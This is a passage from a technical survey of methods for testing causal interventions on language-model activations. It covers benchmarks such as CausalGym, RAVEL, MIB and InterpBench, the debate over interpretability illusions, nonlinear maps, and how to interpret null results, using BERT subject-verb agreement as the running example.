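CausalGym, which Arora, Jurafsky and Potts released in 2024, does this for grammar. One of its tests contrasts sentences such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", where the expected next words are "he" and "she". The experimenter uses the method being tested to find a direction, then swaps the activation's component along it between the two sentences. The score is the natural log of the factor by which the odds change. If the swap moves the odds of "he" against "she" from 9:1 to 1:3, the factor is 27 and the score is ln 27 ≈ 3.3.

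Arora and colleagues tested several methods on the Pythia models, and DAS had the largest effect, ahead of linear probes. But their effect score has no upper limit and doesn't by itself penalize damage to other properties. Khorasani and colleagues tested HDMI on the same sentences but scored the edits with validation probes, so the two sets of results shouldn't be ranked together.

RAVEL, introduced by Huang, Wu and colleagues in the same year, also tests whether an edit changes attributes it should leave alone. It uses things with several attributes, such as cities, which have a country, a continent and a language. Suppose the prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the edit takes its new value from Tokyo.

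- If the edit targets the continent, the model should now answer "Asia".
- If the edit targets the language, it should still answer "Europe".

RAVEL measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same, then averages the two scores. These scores resemble completeness and selectivity, but RAVEL computes them from the model's answers, without a validation probe. On Llama-2-7B, the best method in 2024 was a version of DAS trained both to change the targeted attribute and to preserve the others.

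RAVEL averages two scores: how often an edit changes the target attribute, and how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores 50% because it gets full marks on the second and none on the first. Replacing the whole activation also scores around 50%, because it does well on the first and poorly on the second. A harmonic mean would put both near zero, but with RAVEL's ordinary average, the baseline for comparing scores is 50%.

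### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to more tasks and models. One of its two tracks is about finding where a model stores a particular variable from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. For multiple-choice questions, for example, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

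A participant submits a way of splitting an activation into features, a choice of features that supposedly hold the variable, and the layer and token where they are. The evaluation copies those features from one input to another and checks whether the model's output matches the hypothesis. The score is the percentage of matches, excluding inputs that the model gets wrong without any edit.

Mueller and colleagues ran five methods. DAS learns which subspace to swap. Three others learn a mask that selects which features to swap from a fixed list: the activation's coordinates, its principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The last method swaps the whole activation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) added results for two extensions of DAS, both from one team. The table gives each method's average over the layers of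 Llama-3.1 8B, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | City's continent | City's country | Position of the right answer | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | – | 53 (65) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 81 (94) | – |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on coordinates | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
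| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Mask on principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

Among the original five methods, DAS had the best average in 19 of the 20 combinations of task, model and variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's own coordinates, which agrees with the weak results for sparse autoencoders in AxBench.

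The two extensions improve on DAS by 8 to 12 points on cities. The simple nonlinear step gives no improvement on the carried digit, and the neural network adds 4 points on the position of the answer. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so a score near 90 has a standard error of about 4 points if each question counts once.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may learn to compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model, just as a flexible probe can memorize labels. The neural network here is used only during training, which may reduce this danger, but they still ask for more checks. One such check could be a control task, in which we train the same method to transfer an arbitrary label between inputs and see whether it also succeeds.

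Tuning could also explain part of the improvement. Mueller and colleagues did not thoroughly tune any method. They used the same learning rate for all but one task, and on the city data they trained for a single pass through about 30,000 examples. They fixed the size of the DAS subspace in advance: 16 dimensions for the position of the answer and for the carried digit, an eighth of the activation for cities (512 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama), and half of it for the answer letter (2,048 in Llama). Replacing half of the activation does little to locate a variable.

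MIB's other track handles size more carefully. It tests methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that a model needs for a task. Each method is scored on circuits ranging from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and the final score is the area under the resulting curve, so it doesn't depend on one chosen size. The variable track doesn't do this, although it could by running DAS at several subspace sizes.

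MIB also doesn't show how AlterRep, FGSM and INLP compare, because none of them is among its baselines. It could test a probe's direction as a single feature whose value is replaced with the value from another input, but edits such as FGSM don't fit this format because they take no value from another input.

### When the expected answer is only a hypothesis

The variable track specifies what the output should be if the hypothesis is true, but not whether it is true. When every method scores badly, the methods may be poor or the model may solve the task in some other way. For the carried digit, all methods performed at chance on Gemma-2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carried-digit variable.

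In the same task, badly chosen pairs can easily produce a false success. In 17 + 75 = 92, the ones digits add up to 12, so the model should carry a 1. In 11 + 71 = 82, there is nothing to carry. If we copy the carried digit from the second sum into the first, the answer should drop from 92 to 82. But copying the tens digit of the final answer would also give 82, so this pair can't distinguish the two variables.

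A pair of sums such as 17 + 25 = 42 and 30 + 47 = 77 can show whether an intervention copies the carried digit or the tens digit of the answer. Copying the carried digit from the second sum into the first should give 32, while copying the tens digit of the answer would give 72. On pairs that can't distinguish the two, DAS seemed to find the carried digit in Llama's middle layers, but on random pairs it failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that it had probably found the tens digit of the answer.

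If every sentence pair changed both nouns together, from "The boy with the key" to "The boys with the keys", an edit to the neighbouring noun's number could be mistaken for an edit to the subject's. A fair test needs pairs that change only the subject, pairs that change only the neighbouring noun and pairs that change both.

### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by building the mechanism themselves. Simple cases described earlier include the adding network of Geiger and colleagues, where a weight of zero guarantees that one unit has no effect, and the Mess3 testbed of Emneby and colleagues, where a formula gives the correct output for each belief. Researchers can also compile a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The compiled network does exactly what the program specifies, but its weights are very different from those that training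 produces.

InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a compromise. It consists of small transformers that learn their weights by training, but under constraints that force them to follow a chosen design. The training combines three goals:

1. The network must give the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. When the experimenter swaps the activation of a component that has a role in the design, the output must change as the design predicts.
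3. When the experimenter swaps the activation of any other component, the output must stay the same.

The third goal prevents the network's spare components from implementing a second mechanism. However, these networks may give some methods an advantage, because they were trained to respond cleanly to swaps.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model in this way for MIB's circuit track. It has six layers and 64 numbers per activation, and took 70 hours to train on one processor. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Because the model's true connections are known, MIB scores each method by AUROC, which measures how well the method separates those connections from the rest.

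These methods look for components and don't edit a property, so we can't use the results to rank the methods discussed earlier. But the results let us do something rare, which is to compare how methods rank on a model with a known mechanism and on a real model doing the same task. Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit for certain, so the score there is how far the selected circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's, and 0 is best.

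| Method | Known mechanism: AUROC | GPT-2: distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution with several gradient steps, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution, replacing activations with those of another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact test of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The exact test swaps one connection at a time and measures the effect, while attribution estimates that effect from gradients. The exact test was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the model with a known mechanism. Across the ten methods scored on both models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. Without the exact test, it is about 0.35, which is still weak.

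The rankings may have failed to carry over for several reasons. The exact test is slow, and Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also changes one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The two scores also measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing exactly the right connections. Results from ten methods on one pair of models can't prove that rankings never carry over, but they do show that success on a small model with a known mechanism is not enough to recommend a method for a real one.

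### From small models to large ones

The evidence on whether method rankings hold across real models is mixed. DAS kept its lead in MIB on models from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. But DAS learns its subspace from the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring, so we expect it to do well at any size. Among the methods that edit a property with a probe, AlterRep ranked lower on GPT-2 than on BERT, which shows that rankings can change even between models of similar size. None of these comparisons includes a model near the size of today's leading systems.

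Even in the largest models, a few results are known in advance, and they can at least catch mistakes in an experiment. If we replace the whole activation at the last token after the final layer with that from another prompt, the next word's probabilities must become those of the other prompt. If they don't, the code is wrong. A negative test is available for models that process text from left to right. Two prompts must have identical activations before the first word in which they differ, so if a probe can tell them apart there, there is a bug. *Human Interventions as Labels* includes this test among its standard controls. This test would not work on BERT, where every activation above the first layer can depend on later words.

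## What can a reliable intervention show about what a model represents?

Suppose an edit at the blank changes BERT's prediction from "opens" to "open" in almost every sentence. Suppose also that the edit is complete and selective, and that random edits of the same size have no effect. Concluding that BERT represents subject number along the edited direction would combine four claims that need different evidence.

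| Claim | Meaning in the agreement example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can predict subject number from the activation | High accuracy on new sentences, and much lower accuracy on arbitrary labels |
| Editable | Changing the activation along this direction changes the verb | A larger effect than random edits of the same size |
| Used | In ordinary sentences, differences along this direction help to determine the verb | Signs that natural differences along the direction reach the output |
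| Represented | The activation stands for subject number, correctly or incorrectly | All of the above, plus tests that separate subject number from whatever correlates with it |

The adding network with a zero weight showed that a property can be readable without being used. Less obviously, an edit along a direction that the model doesn't normally use can still change the output.

### When does an activation represent a property?

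Harding proposed three criteria in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). For BERT and subject number, they are:

- *Information.* The activation carries information about subject number.
- *Use.* BERT uses this information to choose the verb.
- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible for the activation to encode the wrong number.

Probes test whether a model's internal state carries information about a feature, and interventions test whether the model uses that information. *Use and usability* (2026) gives two reasons why carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. First, if it were enough, a representation could never be wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses may reach left for an object on the right, yet their internal state carries as much information about the scene as it would without the glasses. Second, information doesn't settle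 what a representation is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one correlates with several features of the scene, and by the information criterion it represents all of them.

BERT's last layer has the same ambiguity. An activation that predicts "The subject is singular" also predicts "The verb ends in -s", because the two nearly always occur together in English. The pronoun "I" helps distinguish them, since it is singular but takes "open" rather than "opens". If the edited direction groups "I" with plural subjects, it encodes the verb form rather than the subject's number. We expect this in the last layer, which has to produce the verb. An earlier layer, or the activation at the subject itself, might group "I" with singular nouns.

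Philosophers disagree about the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because it argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so the possibility of error can't help decide what counts as a representation. It also objects that Harding's criteria tie each representation to one task, which makes the claims less general. In our example, evidence that BERT uses number to choose verbs would not show that it uses number to choose between "himself" and "themselves".

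Whichever view is right, a network's errors are useful evidence about what it represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that compares pairs of inputs, such as faces with the same or different expressions. If the part that records whether two faces match has the value for "same" when the faces differ, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents them, and the misrepresentation may help explain a wrong answer.

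We could look for such cases in BERT, which chooses the wrong verb in about 4,200 of the test sentences (1.38%). Suppose it prefers "open" after "The boy with the keys". We replace the activation's value along the number direction with the value from a singular-subject sentence that BERT gets right. If the activation had wrongly encoded a plural subject, this should make BERT prefer "opens". If it had encoded a singular subject, the swap would change very little, and the error must come from somewhere else. The same test on sentences that BERT gets right should change nothing.

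### A pathway that is normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how an edit can succeed along a direction that plays no normal role. The network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit holds a copy of the input but doesn't affect the output. The second unit would affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third unit carries the input through to the output.

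We can run the network on 1 and try to make it behave as if the input were 5 by swapping in part of the activation (5, 0, 5).

| What we swap | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All of h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Intervening on the mixed direction works as well as intervening on h₃. Because h₁ contains the input, the two activations have different values along the mixed direction, 0.71 and 3.54. Adding this difference along the same direction raises h₂ from 0 to 2, a value that no input produces, and h₂ affects the output.

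Concept removal has the same problem. If we erase the mixed direction from (1, 0, 1), we get (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0. An experimenter would conclude that the network relies on this direction. Swapping all of h₁ and h₂ exposes the mistake, because the effect disappears when we transfer more of the other activation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task described earlier, where the model has to finish a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The property was whether the repeated name ("John") comes first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this property in the main activation after layer 8 and another in the hidden units of that layer's MLP. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden units can't affect its output.

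The table shows what percentage of GPT-2's log-odds preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the main activation, "connected" means readable by three attention heads that earlier work had identified as choosing the name. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping all the hidden units slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and that direction can't reflect anything GPT-2 had learned to do in those weights.

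Makelov and colleagues explain a puzzle about fact editing in the same way. A method called ROME changes one MLP's weights so that, for example, a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Earlier work had found that ROME succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits closely resemble an intervention along one direction. That intervention almost completely stopped working when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part.

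### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label, arguing that a network can have several correct descriptions. The small network computes x, but we can equally describe it as computing x − x + x, with two copies of the input that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that in the small network the distinction depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation turns the mixed direction into the ordinary one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components. They consider this implausible because these components seem to do different jobs.

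Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. They apply it to h₃, the unit the network uses to compute its output. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ looks like an illusion.

This calculation depends on the length of the connected part, which is only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1. If we rescale the connected part to that length, the edited activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. Rescaling closes the gap in this example, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the gap larger. But the mixed direction also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in this network, (0, 2, 1),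 and every connected part points along it. Without rescaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6, and the test rejects both it and h₃.

The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in the small network. This supports the reply's broader point, but the example doesn't show that the test, applied as defined, rejects good directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 directions, and swapping the whole MLP supports the same conclusion.

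The two groups also disagree about whether the effect in GPT-2 is large enough to matter. The MLP edit made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a null result. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the log-odds without changing any answer. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2's usual odds for the right name are much higher, about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the log-odds lowers them to about 6.5 to 1, a substantial shift even though the right name remains more likely.

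Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so training could produce a direction that just outputs the other fact's answer, whereas on the name task they tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening on the main activation, because everything that the model later computes at that token passes through it. Wu and colleagues agree on this practical point. In their own DAS experiments, intervening on the main activation after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP.

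The causal probing experiments on BERT already do this, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. FGSM, for example, also changes coordinates that hardly vary between real sentences. A simple check is to swap the blank's whole activation between "The boy with the keys" and "The boys with the keys". If the whole swap in layer 3 leaves the predicted verb unchanged but a gradient edit there changes it, the edit has probably activated a pathway that BERT doesn't use for number at that point.

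### Edits outside the normal range

The misleading edit in the small network set h₂ to a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tests whether common methods also produce unnatural activations. It compares natural activations with those produced by three kinds of edit: swaps along a difference of averages, sparse autoencoder edits, and DAS. It uses the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

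Swapping part of one activation into another can form a combination that never occurs naturally, even though both activations come from real inputs. This can happen when an edit changes the model's behaviour exactly as intended, so a high success rate doesn't rule it out.

However, whether an edit is misleading depends on whether its unnatural part affects the output, not on how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Suppose we swap h₃ in the small network and also set h₁ to 100. The resulting activation, (100, 0, 5), is about 67 units from the nearest natural one, but h₁ has no effect on the output, so the output of 5 is due to the swap alone. The misleading edit, (3, 2, 1), is only 2.4 units from a natural activation.

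An edit can also do damage just by being large. Transformers repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size. If an edit makes an activation ten times as long, rescaling shrinks everything the edit didn't touch to about a tenth of its usual strength. A linear probe for the number of "keys" can fail to detect this because it reads the activation before the rescaling. The edit then looks perfectly selective, although the later layers receive a much weaker signal about "keys".

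We can reduce these problems by comparing each edited activation with real ones that have the intended values, here a plural subject and a plural neighbour, and weakening the edit if it overshoots them. Methods that learn their edits, such as DAS, can also include a training penalty for moving activations away from these real ones. A penalty based only on distance would reject some harmless edits, but this matters little when another edit works just as well and stays closer to real activations.

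### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

DAS looks for a variable in a linear subspace. If the model encodes the variable nonlinearly, it seems natural to allow a nonlinear map: transform the activation, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, this procedure can match any algorithm for the task to any network that meets five assumptions:

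1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences.
2. Different inputs always have different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

This result applies even to algorithms that nobody would expect BERT to use. For example, an algorithm for subject-verb agreement could first compute whether exactly one of two statements is true: "The subject is plural" and "The sentence has an odd number of letters". It could then use the number of letters again to work out whether the subject is plural, and pick the verb. This algorithm always gives the right answer. If BERT met the assumptions, there would be a map under which swapping the result of the first step between sentences always had the predicted effect on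 the verb.

Roughly speaking, such a map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can assign the right value of the variable to each activation. Its inverse can then send every new combination of values to some activation that produces the required output. In that case, the map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost certainly give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. Because the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, they also tested whether training can find one.

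The experiments used a name task like the one above and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A flexible map reached near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples for untrained models of every size, although the two smallest can't do the task even after training. In a small network that decides whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, flexible maps reached over 80% before the network had learned anything. But training a map didn't always work. For an algorithm that simply copies the first input, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most flexible one was too small.

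The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models encode some properties nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

In their experiments, the largest Pythia model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. The success of a simple map is therefore much better evidence of what the model has learned than the success of an eight-layer one.

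Researchers who use nonlinear maps should report accuracy for maps of several levels of flexibility and fit the same maps to an untrained copy of the network. If a map works equally well on both networks, it shows nothing about what the trained one has learned. Maps fitted to untrained models also worked on held-out examples, so testing on such examples is not enough. A map that fits only the trained network is better evidence, although it may still do part of the computation itself.

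### Do better nonlinear edits show nonlinear representation?

The theorem doesn't directly apply to the gradient edits that did well on GPT-2 and Pythia, because nobody trained those edits to produce a particular verb. The probes learned only to predict subject number, and they are much less flexible than a lookup table. But the edits could still be reliable because the method is flexible, and not because of how the model encodes number. Canby and colleagues write that their results neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis that models encode properties linearly.

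The last layer gives a good reason for doubt. We saw with HDMI that in the last layer of an accurate model, the difference between two verbs' scores is a good linear probe for number. For each pair of verb forms, GPT-2 must therefore have a linear direction that separates singular from plural subjects almost perfectly. Yet AlterRep was much less reliable than FGSM in this layer. Since the layer does encode number linearly, the gap must have something to do with how AlterRep finds or edits the directions.

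One possibility is that the model uses different directions for different verbs, for example one for "open" and "opens" and another for "run" and "runs". An edit made with a neural probe can use a different direction for each sentence, whereas AlterRep uses the same few for all of them. The more flexible edit would then work better even though the encoding is linear for every verb.

This argument doesn't apply to the middle layers, where nonlinear encoding remains a possible explanation. In Pythia-160M, the linear methods are much more reliable in the first and last layers than in the middle layers, but the drop in GPT-2's last layer doesn't fit this pattern.

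We could test the two explanations on artificial data with a linear encoding, made for example by adding a fixed "plural" vector to half of a set of random activations. If FGSM still beat AlterRep, FGSM's higher reliability would not be evidence of nonlinear encoding. In a real model, we could hold the activation constant along all directions from which a linear probe can read grammatical number, and let a gradient edit change only the rest. If the verb still changed, and the edited activations stayed in the normal range, the model would probably be using something that linear probes miss.

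### What can we learn from edits that optimize the output?

Some methods, such as DAS and the HDMI method of Khorasani and colleagues, optimize the output directly. When a method searches for whatever produces "open", its success is little evidence of what the model represents unless the search could have failed. HDMI always succeeds in the last layer if its steps are large enough.

HDMI's direction meets two of Harding's criteria in the last layer: its natural values carry information about number, and the model uses them to choose the verb. But the direction is most naturally described as encoding which verb form comes next. To claim that it represents the subject's number, we would need to test cases where that number doesn't match the verb form, such as sentences with "I", which is singular but usually takes the same verb form as a plural subject ("I walk", "they walk").

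A DAS direction is more informative because DAS can fail. It can only insert values copied from other real sentences, which limits how far it can move the activation, and the same subspace has to work for sentences outside the training data. The GPT-2 results show that these constraints aren't always enough, because a direction can still have some effect when the weights are random. Running the method on an untrained network, or at a location where swapping the whole activation has no effect, shows how much success to expect when the model isn't using the property there.

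### What does a null result show?

Suppose an edit leaves the verb unchanged and its average completeness is low. The edit may have failed to change the subject's number, but whether we can still learn something about BERT depends on how completeness varies across sentences. A counterfactual edit with a completeness of 0.3 might raise the probability of "plural" to 0.3 in every sentence. The subject would still look singular everywhere, so we should expect no effect and would learn nothing about BERT. Alternatively, the edit might succeed completely in 30% of the sentences and fail in the rest. If BERT relied on subject number, its accuracy would then fall from 98.6% to about 69%. If accuracy stayed at 98.6%, that would be evidence that BERT doesn't rely on subject number, at least in the sentences where the edit worked.

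Experimenters should therefore examine the verb separately in sentences where completeness is high. These sentences may be unusual, perhaps because they are short or have no neighbouring noun, so the conclusion applies only to similar sentences.

High completeness makes a null result more informative, but the model may still use the property being tested. In the small network, a validation probe could read the input from h₁, where it is perfectly readable. If we change h₁ from 1 to 5, the edit is a complete success according to this probe, but the output stays at 1. We would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use its input, even though its output is a copy of that input. The network computes its output from another copy of the input, which the edit didn't change.

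To look for a second copy in the same activation, we can train another validation probe after removing the edited directions. If that probe still predicts "singular" from the edited activation, the edit missed some of the information. The second copy may also be at another token, so editing either "boy" or the blank alone might have no effect, while editing both changes the verb. Makelov and colleagues also raise the possibility that backup components are inactive on normal inputs but take over when an edit disturbs the usual ones. A model can then depend on a property in every ordinary sentence and still give the same answer after the edit.

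The number of sentences also limits what a null result can show. If the verb changes in none of 300 sentences, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Comparing probabilities instead of counting changed verbs can reveal smaller effects.

Swapping the whole activation at the same location helps to interpret a null result from editing number. If the swap doesn't change the verb either, the activation there doesn't normally affect the choice of verb, and the null result isn't evidence about whether BERT uses number elsewhere. The layer-by-layer erasure results suggest that the blank in layer 8 is one such location. If the whole swap does change the verb but a highly complete edit of number doesn't, either the edit missed a copy of the number information or the verb depends on something else in that activation. If a search for further copies also finds none, that is good evidence that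 BERT doesn't use subject number at that layer and token.
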